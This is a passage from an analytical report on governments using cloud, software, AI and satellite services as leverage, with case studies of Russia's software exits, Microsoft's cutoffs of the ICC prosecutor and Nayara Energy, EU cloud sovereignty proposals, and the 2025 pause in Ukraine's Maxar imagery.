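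The wording of the European ban has the same effect. It prohibits supplying software, so a company that hosts a database has to stop, but nobody has to remove a permanent copy of a drawing program that a customer bought in 2019. The Commission wanted to deprive Russian users of the latest software, which does damage more slowly than cutting off a hosted service. An engineer can keep designing parts with a five-year-old program, although it becomes easier to hack and less able to open files from newer versions.

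Microsoft's letter, which BleepingComputer (2024) reproduces, warned hosted customers that they would no longer be able to reach any data stored in the products. The notice period mattered so much because customers needed time to download their data. A hospital group with 500 terabytes of scans in a foreign cloud would need about 46 days to download them over a one-gigabit connection running at full speed. Three months' notice would be enough, but an order like the one Anthropic received would leave it no time.

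Microsoft also seems to have cut more than the EU required. The Russian state news agency TASS compiled a list of over fifty products that Microsoft cut, including Visual Studio, a tool for writing programs, and development kits for Media Player. Neither is obviously software for running a business or designing machinery. The EU's list also includes "typical components" of the software it bans, and Microsoft may have read that phrase broadly to avoid penalties. Individual users in Russia kept their access.

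### Shortages, replacements and the grey market

Russia's first serious problem was a shortage of servers, because organisations leaving foreign clouds in March 2022 all needed domestic capacity at once. Stratfor's *Data Storage, Cloud Computing Capacity Could Run Out in Under Two Months* (2022) describes officials' fear that the state would run short by May, partly because many government offices had been using foreign cloud companies. Server prices rose sharply, banks stopped lending to data centre operators, and Chinese suppliers paused deliveries. Officials discussed renting commercial capacity under a simplified procedure and taking over the servers of departing companies, an early sign of Russia's later seizures of foreign assets.

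These reports all go back to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The digital ministry was alarmed enough to call in executives from Sberbank, Rostelecom and Yandex, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian govt faces computing shortage due to sanctions*. But government services did not collapse that May. The forecast probably assumed that demand would keep growing and that no new supply would arrive, and a government in an emergency can change both. For example, much of the storage held city surveillance recordings, which a city can keep for fewer days.

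Replacing the software took much longer. The Record reports that up to 90% of corporate and state clients used Microsoft, and that many did not hurry to leave after 2022. The Moscow Times reports that about 30% of Russian companies' corporate information was stored in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. Neither outlet explains how its figure was calculated, so the figures show only that the dependence was heavy. The delay is understandable because the old systems still worked and moving was expensive. Staff have to learn new programs, and fonts and file formats differ between Microsoft's systems and Russian ones.

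Customers could move their email and file storage to Russian services such as Yandex 360 or those of VK, another large Russian internet company. Softline recommended both, along with a product of its own. Much of what we know about the cutoffs comes from Softline, which was selling the replacements and had a reason to make the danger sound urgent. Russia had nothing comparable to SAP's and Oracle's products for a bank's core systems. Large banks asked the government to let them delay their switch to domestic technology until 2027, five years after the first suspensions. Banks also have an interest in exaggerating the difficulty, but replacing the system that records every account takes a long time in any country.

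Russia also lost people who could have done this work. The Atlantic Council estimates that at least 100,000 technologists had left the country by December 2022. The software exits can explain only part of that, since many Russians also left to avoid the draft.

Many customers kept using Western products. In 2022 Russia legalised importing many goods without the brand owner's consent, and government agencies and large companies bought banned technology through intermediaries abroad. Cisco's network equipment was still arriving through resellers in Asia and Turkey a year after the company left. Other organisations paid for Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts. Officials also discussed dropping penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions.

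These methods work best for products that keep running whatever their maker does, such as a smuggled router or a pirated copy of a design program. A cloud subscription in the name of a Kazakh affiliate lasts only until Microsoft notices that all the users are in Moscow. All of these methods bring extra burdens, either middlemen's fees or missing updates and security risks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total burden, because it is spread across thousands of companies and hard to separate from the effects of other sanctions.

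### AI models and chips

The EU did not ban AI services for the Russian government and Russian companies until 23 October 2025. It defined these services as access to models or to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them. The same package covers high-performance computing, including the rental of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) gives the starting date as 25 November, which left customers about a month. Because the EU treated access as a service, it avoided the question that made Lutnick's letter legally doubtful, which was whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

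The ban on models probably had little effect on Russian users. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in Russia, and Yandex and Sberbank have their own models. Russian users can also download Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, whose developer is outside the EU's jurisdiction.

The ban on renting processors may matter more. The United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since the invasion, but until November 2025 EU law did not specifically stop a Russian company from renting the same chips in a European data centre. Physical chips can still reach Russia through the same kind of middlemen who supply Cisco's equipment. One or two servers with the best chips can run a copy of Kimi K3, so even modest smuggling could give a ministry enough to use it. Training a competitive new model takes many thousands of chips working together and engineers to keep them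 running, which is much harder to arrange in secret. The controls therefore limit Russia's ability to develop leading models more than its ability to use models developed elsewhere.

Since 25 May 2026, the EU has also barred its companies from selling Russian customers managed security services, in which an outside firm monitors a client's network for attacks, according to Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package*. This adds to the harm from missing updates, because outdated software needs closer monitoring.

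### Costs without a change of policy

The wider sanctions on Russia are coercive, since Western governments have said many times that they want it to end the war. The software and AI bans fit the definition of denial better. The Commission said the 2023 ban was meant to hamper Russia's industrial capacities, and OFAC presented the American rule as part of an effort to disrupt the defence industry's reliance on Western IT. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2032* (2025) justifies the ban on Russian liquefied gas partly as pressure on Russia to stop the war, but for AI and computing services it mentions only their contribution to Russia's technological capabilities.

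The exits failed as coercion. Russia was still bombing Ukrainian cities in July 2026, and the EU adopted its 21st package of sanctions in response. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) states that Russia's economy is slowing sharply and that its sovereign wealth fund has used up more than two-thirds of its liquid assets since the war began. The Commission has an interest in showing that sanctions hurt Russia, but even if its account is accurate, war spending and the energy and financial sanctions must have caused far more of the damage than the loss of business software.

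The exits worked better as denial, though it is hard to say by how much. Russian companies had to rebuild systems that had worked well, and some are still doing so. But a weapons factory with permanent licences could keep designing parts, and it had two years to find a supplier in Turkey or stock up on hardware before the bans took effect. The factories that mattered most to the war also had the most help from the state in getting round the bans.

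The Kremlin predictably did not give way. It treated the war as vital, and the exits mainly hurt companies and IT departments that had little say over the war. Nobody had promised to restore Microsoft's services in return for a particular step, and Microsoft could not have made that promise itself while three governments were setting the rules. The exits also suited the Russian government's existing policy of promoting domestic software. Hirschman thought that a supplier's influence depends partly on how many people in the customer's country want the trade to continue. After 2022, Russian software companies had good reason not to want it back, because their strongest competitors had left.

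An overnight cutoff in March 2022 would have been much harder for Russia to withstand. The state was short of storage, most organisations depended on Microsoft, and few had copied their data. The cutoff would have caused real disruption, including in hospitals and in the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies, which is one reason no government ordered it. It probably would not have ended the war, since Russia later accepted far larger losses in money and lives.

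### A smaller country without its own cloud industry

Russia was unusually well placed to cope with their exit. It had large internet companies, its own operating systems and many trained programmers, even after many others had left. OODA Loop's *Russian Technological Sovereignty* cites an estimate that Russia's commercial data centres held about 55,800 racks of equipment at the start of 2022. A smaller country, with five million people and ministries that run on an American cloud, may have no local company able to take over even the ministries' email.

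In the earlier example, a mid-sized country's telephone company owns a $2 billion data centre that an American company operates. If the operator left with three months' notice, the country would still have the building and the chips. Blocks & Files' *Could Russia plug the cloud gap with abandoned Western tech?* cites one analyst's estimate that Russia could put departing companies' servers back to work in two to three months. That estimate is for ordinary cloud capacity and assumes plenty of local engineers. A country without those engineers would have to hire another foreign operator, and if the first one left within hours, the ministries would have no service until the new one took over.

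The effect of a cutoff would depend largely on how many suppliers joined it. The United States, the EU and Britain acted together against Russia, and even Chinese companies held back at first, partly because of sanctions. A small country in a trade dispute with Washington alone could probably still turn to a European or Chinese provider. It would need far less capacity than Russia did, so a single provider might be enough. But it would still depend on a foreign provider, which could charge more if it knew the country was desperate.

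The demand would probably be smaller too. Russia would have had to give up a war, whereas a small country might only have to drop a tax on American technology companies. If the tax raised $50 million a year and losing cloud services would cost $500 million, its government could sensibly give in before any service was switched off. We therefore can't infer much from Russia's refusal about how such a country would respond.

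The Russian experience is a better guide to how long replacement takes. Customers could move their email in months, while banks wanted five years to replace the systems that run their accounts. Most AI use today is closer to email, since an office that loses one chatbot can open another the same day. But if a ministry lets a foreign company's AI agents run its payroll and benefits, and builds its records and procedures around them, replacing them could take years.

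## Microsoft services at the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

The software bans against Russia applied to a whole country. Sanctions can also name a single person or company, and in 2025 two Microsoft customers lost services after such sanctions. One was the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. He was on an American sanctions list. The other was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner on a European sanctions list.

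### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024, judges at the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In response, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (Trump, 2025), issued on 6 February 2025, froze any American assets of the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and barred Americans from providing him with "funds, goods, or services". The ban overrides existing contracts. It also covers the foreign branches, subsidiaries and employees of American companies, so Microsoft could not avoid it by serving the court from a Dutch office. Foreigners who give Khan "technological support" can be sanctioned themselves.

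By mid-May, Khan had lost his court email. Court staff cited by the Associated Press said that Microsoft had cancelled the address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* said the company was in touch with the court "throughout the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

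Both accounts can be true, since closing one mailbox is different from cutting off an institution with 900 staff. Nobody seems to dispute that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, but it is unclear who closed it. Microsoft did not say in its statement and refused to explain what it meant by "disconnecting" Khan, according to Techzine. The court won't comment either. Microsoft may have acted alone, or its lawyers may have warned the court that keeping Khan on the system put the whole contract at risk, and the court's own administrators may then have removed the account. Court staff who spoke to the Associated Press may not have known what the lawyers said to each other.

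Khan needed a new mailbox either way, but other customers would want to know whether Microsoft negotiated first, because negotiation gives them time to copy their data. According to a German business magazine cited by heise online, Microsoft's lawyers have since concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers decide which of their employees may use it. On that view, Microsoft would not step in if another customer's employee were added to the sanctions list.

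### From one official to the whole court

Washington also sanctioned eight judges and the two deputy prosecutors during 2025. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article, puts the maximum criminal penalty for Americans who provide services to them at twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. Under Microsoft's new position, it was up to the court whether the sanctioned judges kept their accounts. But the sanctions disrupted work in other ways, and the court reportedly shut some staff out of entire case files.

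Accounts of the damage differ. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's investigation in Sudan had come to a standstill, citing the lawyer of a court employee who was suing over the sanctions and had reason to stress the harm. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info in early 2026 that the sanctions had slowed the prosecutor's office at first but had not stopped its investigations. Thorne's judgement seems safer because he had several more months of evidence to consider.

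The court relied on American companies for much more than email. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company, for software that stores and analyses evidence. It keeps electronic evidence in a system from a Boston company, and it uses AI to sort the reports of crimes that victims and campaigners send in. After Khan's exclusion, staff began making backup copies of evidence. On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company, but it was still using Microsoft products months later. According to the Russian technology publication CNews, in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), the court decided in September 2026 to give up every IT system owned by a company under American jurisdiction.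 Khan replaced his mailbox quickly, but the court was still planning its full departure nineteen months after the first order.

The court may not have that much time left. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court as a whole and gave it and its supporters six months to respond. Thorne had predicted that such a step would bring the court to a halt. An unnamed source agreed, telling Justice Info that the court also depends on digital services to pay staff and run its security.

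The US Treasury apparently prevented this with a licence issued the same day. It lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, and it has no end date. This account comes from Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026) and calls for some caution, because the Russian state outlet is relaying a Dutch newspaper's story. But the story includes a reply to the newspaper from the State Department, which said that sanctions often come with exemptions where these suit American economic and security interests. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) is harder to assess. The Russian daily reported on 24 September that Microsoft had already stopped working with the court. Neither side has confirmed this, and the story may be a garbled version of the court's own decision to leave.

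If the licence is as described, it keeps the court running but also gives Washington something to withdraw, since the Treasury can generally amend or revoke its licences at any time. Of the cutoffs discussed so far, this comes closest to textbook coercion of a foreign customer. Trump's 2025 order left little doubt that the United States wants to end the court's cases against Americans and Israelis. There is now a deadline, and the operator's home government controls the supply.

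The threat may still fail, because conceding could harm the court more than a year of chaos would. If it dropped a case to keep its software, it would have trouble persuading anyone that its other judgments were independent. Washington may also have other targets in mind. In an interview in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), Thorne suggests that the administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot".

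### An Indian refiner on a European list

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara in its 18th package against Russia. Rosneft, the Russian oil major, and a consortium that includes a Russian investment group each own 49.13% of Nayara. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations.

Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams and the rest of its office software. Employees could not open company data they needed for daily work, and Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* reports that they turned to Rediff, an Indian email company, to stay in touch. According to PTI's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*, Nayara complained that it had fully paid for its licences and got no notice, and argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend the services.

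Nayara was probably right about American and Indian law, but Microsoft had reason to worry about European law. When the EU lists a company, its assets are frozen and nobody under EU jurisdiction may make funds or "economic resources" available to it. Under the European Commission's guidance, labour and services can count as economic resources. The rule binds the European subsidiaries of American companies. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) explains that this could affect a customer in Gujarat because Microsoft's support staff, code and servers are spread across countries and closely connected. If an engineer in Dublin repaired a server that held Nayara's mail, a European company might have served a listed customer. Suspending everything and working out the details later was the quickest way to rule that out. Microsoft has not published its reasoning, so this explanation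 is an inference from the rules. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft to cut the service or to restore it.

Nayara went to court on 28 July. In Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav heard Nayara's lawyers, with nobody present for Microsoft, and called Microsoft to a hearing on 30 July, but did not order it to restore anything. By then, the services were already back. Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025) records that Kaurav closed the case, allowed Nayara to return if necessary, and left all the parties' rights and arguments open. On 6 August he added that Nayara could send Microsoft a list of grievances, which the court expected Microsoft to address.

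Kaurav never decided whether Microsoft had broken its contract, or whether European sanctions can excuse a supplier from performing a contract in India. Nayara had not asked him to settle these questions. Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court, Microsoft and Nayara* describes a petition under Section 9 of India's arbitration law, which lets a judge grant temporary protection while arbitrators settle the underlying dispute. The orders therefore do not support Nayara's announcement that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", which WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated in its headline.

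Nayara credits the court for Microsoft's decision to give way, while Microsoft mentioned only "ongoing discussions with the European Union". The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, because a company's lawyers have to find an answer quickly once a hearing date is set. But Microsoft may also have learned from the EU that it could lawfully continue, and neither side has published a licence or letter that would show why it gave way.

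The EU's aim was to reduce Russia's oil income, and it does not seem to have wanted anything from the loss of email. The listing did far more damage to Nayara through shipping than through the loss of email. Tanker owners wanted to end their contracts, and the refinery had to cut production because it was running out of places to store fuel.

### Why suppliers cut more than the law requires

Lawyers call this over-compliance, when a company refuses business that sanctions allow, or probably allow, to be sure of avoiding business they forbid. This is often sensible for the company. Suppose a supplier makes $200,000 a year from a customer that has just appeared on a sanctions list. Its lawyers are 95% sure that it may continue, but if they are wrong, fines and legal fees will come to $10 million. The expected loss from continuing is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, so the supplier drops a customer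 it could very probably have kept. The managers who decide may also face prison if continuing turns out to be illegal, and they gain almost nothing from keeping the customer.

Vague rules make this worse because they make the lawyers less confident. Campaigners who work with the ICC told Justice Info that they ask themselves daily what "material support" means. Staff at the court joked that they could not even lend Khan a pen. Senior people at two American human rights organisations said their groups had stopped working with the court altogether, although only Khan was on the list at the time.

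Switching to a local supplier doesn't help much if that supplier also fears American penalties. In September 2026, before Washington had sanctioned the court itself, the Dutch cloud and secure-email company ProcoliX gave up its contracts there for that reason, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). ProcoliX isn't American, but Trump's order threatens foreigners who support listed people, and a small company that needs an American bank or American software would be unlikely to survive being listed.

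Some customers cannot go without a service while lawyers work out whether it can legally continue. Christakis writes that Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut off its software throughout Venezuela to comply with an American order, then obtained a licence and restored it within weeks. Designers could tolerate such a disruption, but Amsterdam Trade Bank could not. In 2022, its Russian parent came under American and British sanctions, other banks blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts, and many of its IT suppliers warned that they could no longer support it. The bank went bankrupt even though it was solvent and the Dutch authorities had not sanctioned it.

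Governments can reduce over-compliance by saying clearly what remains legal. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers for this purpose, and the October 2026 licence, if accurately reported, serves the same purpose for American IT firms. But a government may prefer to leave the rules unclear, since frightened companies will then cut off more services than it could justify ordering them to. Thorne believes the American sanctions were partly meant to spread uncertainty and panic inside the court.

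### What Nayara had that the court lacked

Unlike the provider in the example above, which lost nothing by dropping its customer, Microsoft had a lot to lose by cutting off Nayara. An Indian judge could have ordered Microsoft's Indian company to restore the service and punished it for disobeying. The Indian government had publicly rejected unilateral sanctions, and Microsoft sells to companies and public offices across India, many of which must have been watching. The ICC is a tiny customer by comparison. Licences for its 900 staff, at $50 a month each, would bring in about $540,000 a year.

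Still, the court and the market probably mattered less than the fact that the sanctions came from the EU. Microsoft could try to comply by keeping European staff and servers away from Nayara's account and having people elsewhere manage it. It had no such option with Khan, because Trump's order covers the parent company and all its foreign subsidiaries. A Dutch judge could in principle have ordered Microsoft's Dutch subsidiary to reopen the mailbox, but Microsoft would then have had to break either Dutch or American law, and the American penalties include prison. If the US had sanctioned Nayara instead, the Delhi petition would probably have achieved much less.

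The EU also had little reason to object when Microsoft restored Nayara's email, whereas Trump's order was meant to cut Khan off from American services.

The size of the European market gave the court some indirect help. According to an unnamed source in the Justice Info article, states in contact with Washington warned that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American companies too. Those companies do a great deal of business in Europe, where many customers were already nervous. The October licence fits this argument well, particularly as the State Department mentioned economic interests, but it doesn't prove that the argument persuaded anyone.

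### Which of the suppliers' remedies would survive an American order

The large cloud companies began making promises to European customers even before Khan's story became public. The test of each promise is how well it would protect a European ministry if the US government ordered an American operator to stop serving it.

The weakest safeguard is Microsoft's contract clause for European governments about fighting a suspension in court, because customers could lose the service before a judge ruled. A judge did give Eric Iverson, an American lawyer investigating genocide in Sudan for the ICC, temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025, but this came more than three months after Trump's order and protected only him. Because the clause concerns orders to suspend cloud operations, sanctions on one official or agency might not trigger it. Microsoft's theory that the customer decides who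 gets access doesn't help when the customer itself is on the sanctions list, as the ICC now is.

Different kinds of "sovereign" cloud would fare very differently. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its own infrastructure and EU-resident staff, and Amazon designed it to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. This would protect customers against a cut cable or interference by an administrator in Seattle. But Amazon owns it, and an order drafted like Trump's would bind the subsidiary and its employees directly. The service would continue only if local managers were willing to defy American law and their own employer.

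A cloud that a European company runs under licence should last longer. Google offers one in France through Thales, the French defence and technology group. An American order would not normally bind the French operator, so the service could keep running, but Google would have to stop supplying updates and expert help. No one knows how long the service would then remain safe to use, though months seems more realistic than years for software this complicated. The operator might also back out for fear of the consequences, as ProcoliX did.

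Several suppliers also sell versions, such as Microsoft 365 Local, that run on the customer's own premises, some with no outside connection. These are the nearest equivalent to the permanent licences that kept Russian factories working. They would keep working almost normally through a crisis of a few weeks, provided the software does not need to check its licence with the supplier.

Escrow is meant to solve the problem of updates by having a third party hold a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier can no longer do its job. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if needed. This could work legally if the partners receive their rights, and the escrow agent receives its instructions, before any order arrives, so that nobody at Microsoft has to act afterwards. But the partners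 would be taking over an enormous body of code that they had never maintained. Unless they had engineers who had already practised building and repairing it, the code would be of little use in a crisis, though it might shorten a rebuilding effort that takes years.

openDesk, the ICC's choice, would best survive an order to cut off service. Its developer belongs to the German state, which is a member of the court, and anyone may copy and maintain the code. An open-weight AI model on the court's own servers would offer similar protection for sorting evidence. But moving takes a long time, as the ICC's experience already shows, and the customer has to do it before such an order is issued.

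### The EU's proposed cloud law

European governments could push suppliers towards the stronger options by refusing to buy the weaker ones. The European Commission proposed a law along these lines on 3 June 2026. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) notes that three foreign companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Member states would have to assess which public services need protection from foreign interference, and buy cloud services certified at a matching level. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels.

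| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Main protection against a foreign order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Machines and data normally stay in the EU |
| 2 | Yes, with safeguards | The provider must show that its owner cannot disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions |
| 3 | Only if the Commission approves its home country | Level 2 safeguards, with EU citizens as staff |
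| 4 | No | No foreign company may control the development of the software either |

Services at level 4 would continue under an American order, as would those at level 3 unless the Commission had approved the United States. Services at level 1 would not. Level 2 is difficult because it requires an American-owned provider to guarantee that American sanctions won't bind it. Under an order like Trump's, no subsidiary could honestly guarantee that as a matter of law. It could only show that its parent company has no technical means of stopping the service, and auditors would have to decide whether that was enough.

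Critics expect the rules in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to be lenient. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that level 2 leaves room for the American companies' sovereign clouds. They calculate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, and conclude that the law would probably preserve the status quo. They also object that the proposal omits hardware. This omission matters less in a short crisis, since installed chips keep working, but it would limit any European cloud that needed to grow during a long one.

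The law would also leave out many of the organisations whose failure would do the most harm. Banks, hospitals and energy companies could use the same criteria, but WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) explains that private firms would not have to. The ICC is not an EU body, so it would have to decide for itself whether to use a certified service.

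None of this is in force. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the act as a proposal on 18 November 2026 and reported objections, mostly from non-EU companies and groups, that it is discriminatory. Members of the European Parliament were then arguing that it should give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The act will almost certainly come too late for the American deadline in The Hague in April 2027.

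The safeguards would not have helped Nayara either, because they apply to foreign sanctions and exempt measures that are legitimate under EU law. A European provider would still have to cut off a company on the EU's own list. Christakis proposes that democracies agree on how sanctions apply to digital services, with quick contact between authorities and protection for essential services. Such an agreement could well have prevented Nayara's days without email, since nobody in Brussels seems to have wanted that outage. It would do little to protect a customer if the supplier's home government wants the service to stop.

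## Ukraine's loss of American satellite imagery in March 2025

Microsoft's two customers lost services because of sanctions, but Ukraine lost American satellite imagery in March 2025 without any sanctions or order to a company. The US government was paying for the imagery, so it could close Ukraine's accounts itself. Ukraine was a partner at war, and Washington wanted it to negotiate with Russia and sign an agreement on its minerals. Washington restored the accounts within about a week, just after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. But it had also stopped military aid and intelligence sharing, so it is hard to tell what the loss of imagery achieved.

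### From the minerals talks to Jeddah

In February 2025 the Trump administration demanded $500 billion of Ukraine's mineral wealth as repayment for wartime aid. President Volodymyr Zelensky refused, saying Washington offered no specific security guarantees in return. Shalal and Roulette report in the Reuters article *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* that he also rejected a detailed proposal to give the US government and American firms half of Ukraine's critical minerals. On 28 February he and Trump argued at the White House, and the administration then accused Ukraine of not being ready for peace.

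The United States paused military aid first (Madhani, Miller and Mascaro (2025), *Trump pauses U.S. military aid to Ukraine as he pressures Zelensky*). On 4 March Zelensky publicly offered a release of prisoners and a truce in the air and at sea as first steps, if Russia did the same (Romanenko (2025), *Zelenskyy outlines first stages for truce, urges Russia to act similarly*). The next day the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing too. A Ukrainian official said the pause covered all intelligence, not only information for attacks inside Russia (Bruton (2025), *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*).

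Ratcliffe explained that Trump "had a real question" about Zelensky's commitment to the peace process. He expected the pause to "go away" because Zelensky had since written to Trump that he was willing to negotiate (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Freezes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2025)).

Ukrainian users then lost access to satellite images that the American company Maxar supplied through a US government programme. Maxar had confirmed this by 7 March, according to DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) describes notices telling users that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request" and that they should reset their passwords. A new password could not have restored access, so the notice was probably automatic.

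American and Ukrainian delegations met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March. Ukraine said it was ready to accept an immediate 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too, and the United States said it would immediately lift the intelligence pause and resume military aid. The President of Ukraine's *Joint Statement of Ukrainian and American delegations following their meeting in Jeddah* (2025) also commits both presidents to conclude the minerals agreement as soon as possible. Ukrainian users reported on 12 March that their imagery was coming back, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

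### A service that somebody else pays for

The programme is called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD). The US National Reconnaissance Office buys images from commercial satellite companies, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shares them through an online portal that Maxar runs. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports more than 400,000 users in the US government and more than 55 partner countries.

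Ukraine's analysts had accounts on this portal, but the contract was between Maxar and the US government. When the agency suspended the accounts, Maxar was still serving its customer and probably lost no money. The agency used a customer's ordinary power to decide who may use what it has bought, so it did not need a licence rule or a threat of penalties. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, by contrast, rested on doubtful legal authority. Nayara could at least take Microsoft to court over its licences, but Ukraine had no contract to enforce.

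Several industry sources told Breaking Defense that Ukraine could still buy imagery directly from their companies, and that Washington had not stopped those companies from photographing the country. Maxar said its other customer programmes had not changed. It has contracts with dozens of allied and partner governments, and it said each customer decides how to use and share the data. A European government with its own contract could therefore keep using its imagery and, if its terms allowed, share some with Kyiv.

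The American government can interfere with such contracts through a power known as shutter control, which lets it restrict what American satellite companies collect and sell. The same industry sources said that the government had never used this power to block sales abroad. Using it against Ukraine would have meant acting openly against American companies and alarming their other foreign customers. A direct contract with an American company is therefore much safer than a borrowed account, but less safe than a contract with a company outside American jurisdiction.

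The same applies to AI. If a donor government buys 10,000 subscriptions to an AI model for a partner country's ministries, it can withdraw them within hours, and the developer has no reason to object. If the ministries sign the contract themselves and the donor funds it a year in advance, the donor can only refuse to pay for the following year. The ministries would then have months to find other funding, although the developer's home government could still intervene.

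### How much the imagery contributed to the ceasefire decision

The three pauses together look like coercion. Washington imposed a loss, its officials said roughly what they objected to, and Ukraine could end the loss by changing its position. The demand for "commitment to the peace process" was vague at first, but in Jeddah it became a specific proposal that Ukraine could accept. Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine* similarly concludes that the episode demonstrates the use of intelligence as leverage.

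Ukraine's concession was fairly small. It had already offered a truce in the air and at sea before Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause, and it took the same offer to Jeddah. Zelensky said in his address that evening that the Americans had proposed going further, with a complete ceasefire along the entire front line (President of Ukraine, *The American Side Understands Our Arguments and Considers Our Proposals*, 2025). So the loss of intelligence and imagery can explain, at most, the step from a partial truce to a full one. The earlier offer may have been partly a response to the military aid pause, which came just before it, but France and Britain had also been proposing a one-month truce in the air and at sea.

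If Russia refused, accepting would also do Ukraine little harm, because Ukraine would not have to stop fighting alone. Zelensky said that nobody in Ukraine trusted Russia, but that he wanted Trump to see he was serious about ending the war, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine doesn't trust Russia but wants to show Trump readiness for peace*. A leader would say this whether or not the pauses had forced him to accept. His stated aim does fit the situation, though, since a Russian refusal would have shifted the blame to Moscow.

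The loss of imagery probably contributed very little to the pressure on Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine's Access To Satellite Imagery* reports that Ukrainians used Maxar's pictures mainly to follow Russian troop movements and check damage to important sites. Losing them for five days would have made planning harder. The intelligence pause was more dangerous. Just Security's *What Just Happened* explains that American warnings had let Ukraine activate air defences, move valuable equipment and send civilians to shelter before Russian attacks. Militarnyi adds that Ukraine used American intelligence to aim precision weapons near the front. Military aid supplied many of the weapons.

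Ukraine would very likely have accepted the same proposal even if Washington had kept supplying imagery and stopped everything else. If it had lost only the imagery, Ukraine could have bought some of the same pictures and would have had little reason to change its position on the front line. Zelensky's address mentions the return of military aid and intelligence support, but not satellite pictures. Officials seem to have cut the imagery because they applied a general instruction on support for Ukraine to every programme it covered, not because anyone thought the cut would be decisive.

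### The reported threat to Starlink

Cutting off Starlink would have put much more pressure on Ukraine, whose army relies on the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX for communications and for flying drones. Shalal and Roulette cite three sources who said that after Zelensky turned down the first minerals proposal, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off the service. One of the sources, who had been briefed on the talks, said the issue came up again when Zelensky met the American envoy Keith Kellogg on 20 February, and that the Americans warned of an imminent shutoff if there was no minerals deal.

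Musk called the story false and accused Reuters of lying, but Reuters stood by it, according to an updated version in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. In March, Musk promised that SpaceX would never use Starlink as "a bargaining chip", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off (CTV News' *Say thank you, Rubio tells Poland amid Ukraine Starlink spat*).

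Rubio's denial contradicts the Reuters story, but Musk's promise does not, because Reuters was describing what government negotiators said, not what SpaceX planned. Three sources are reasonable evidence that somebody raised the subject, but the account of an explicit ultimatum comes from one unnamed person who may not have been present. Ukraine kept its service and went on negotiating. Even a remark that officials could later deny would have worried Kyiv, given how much it had to lose.

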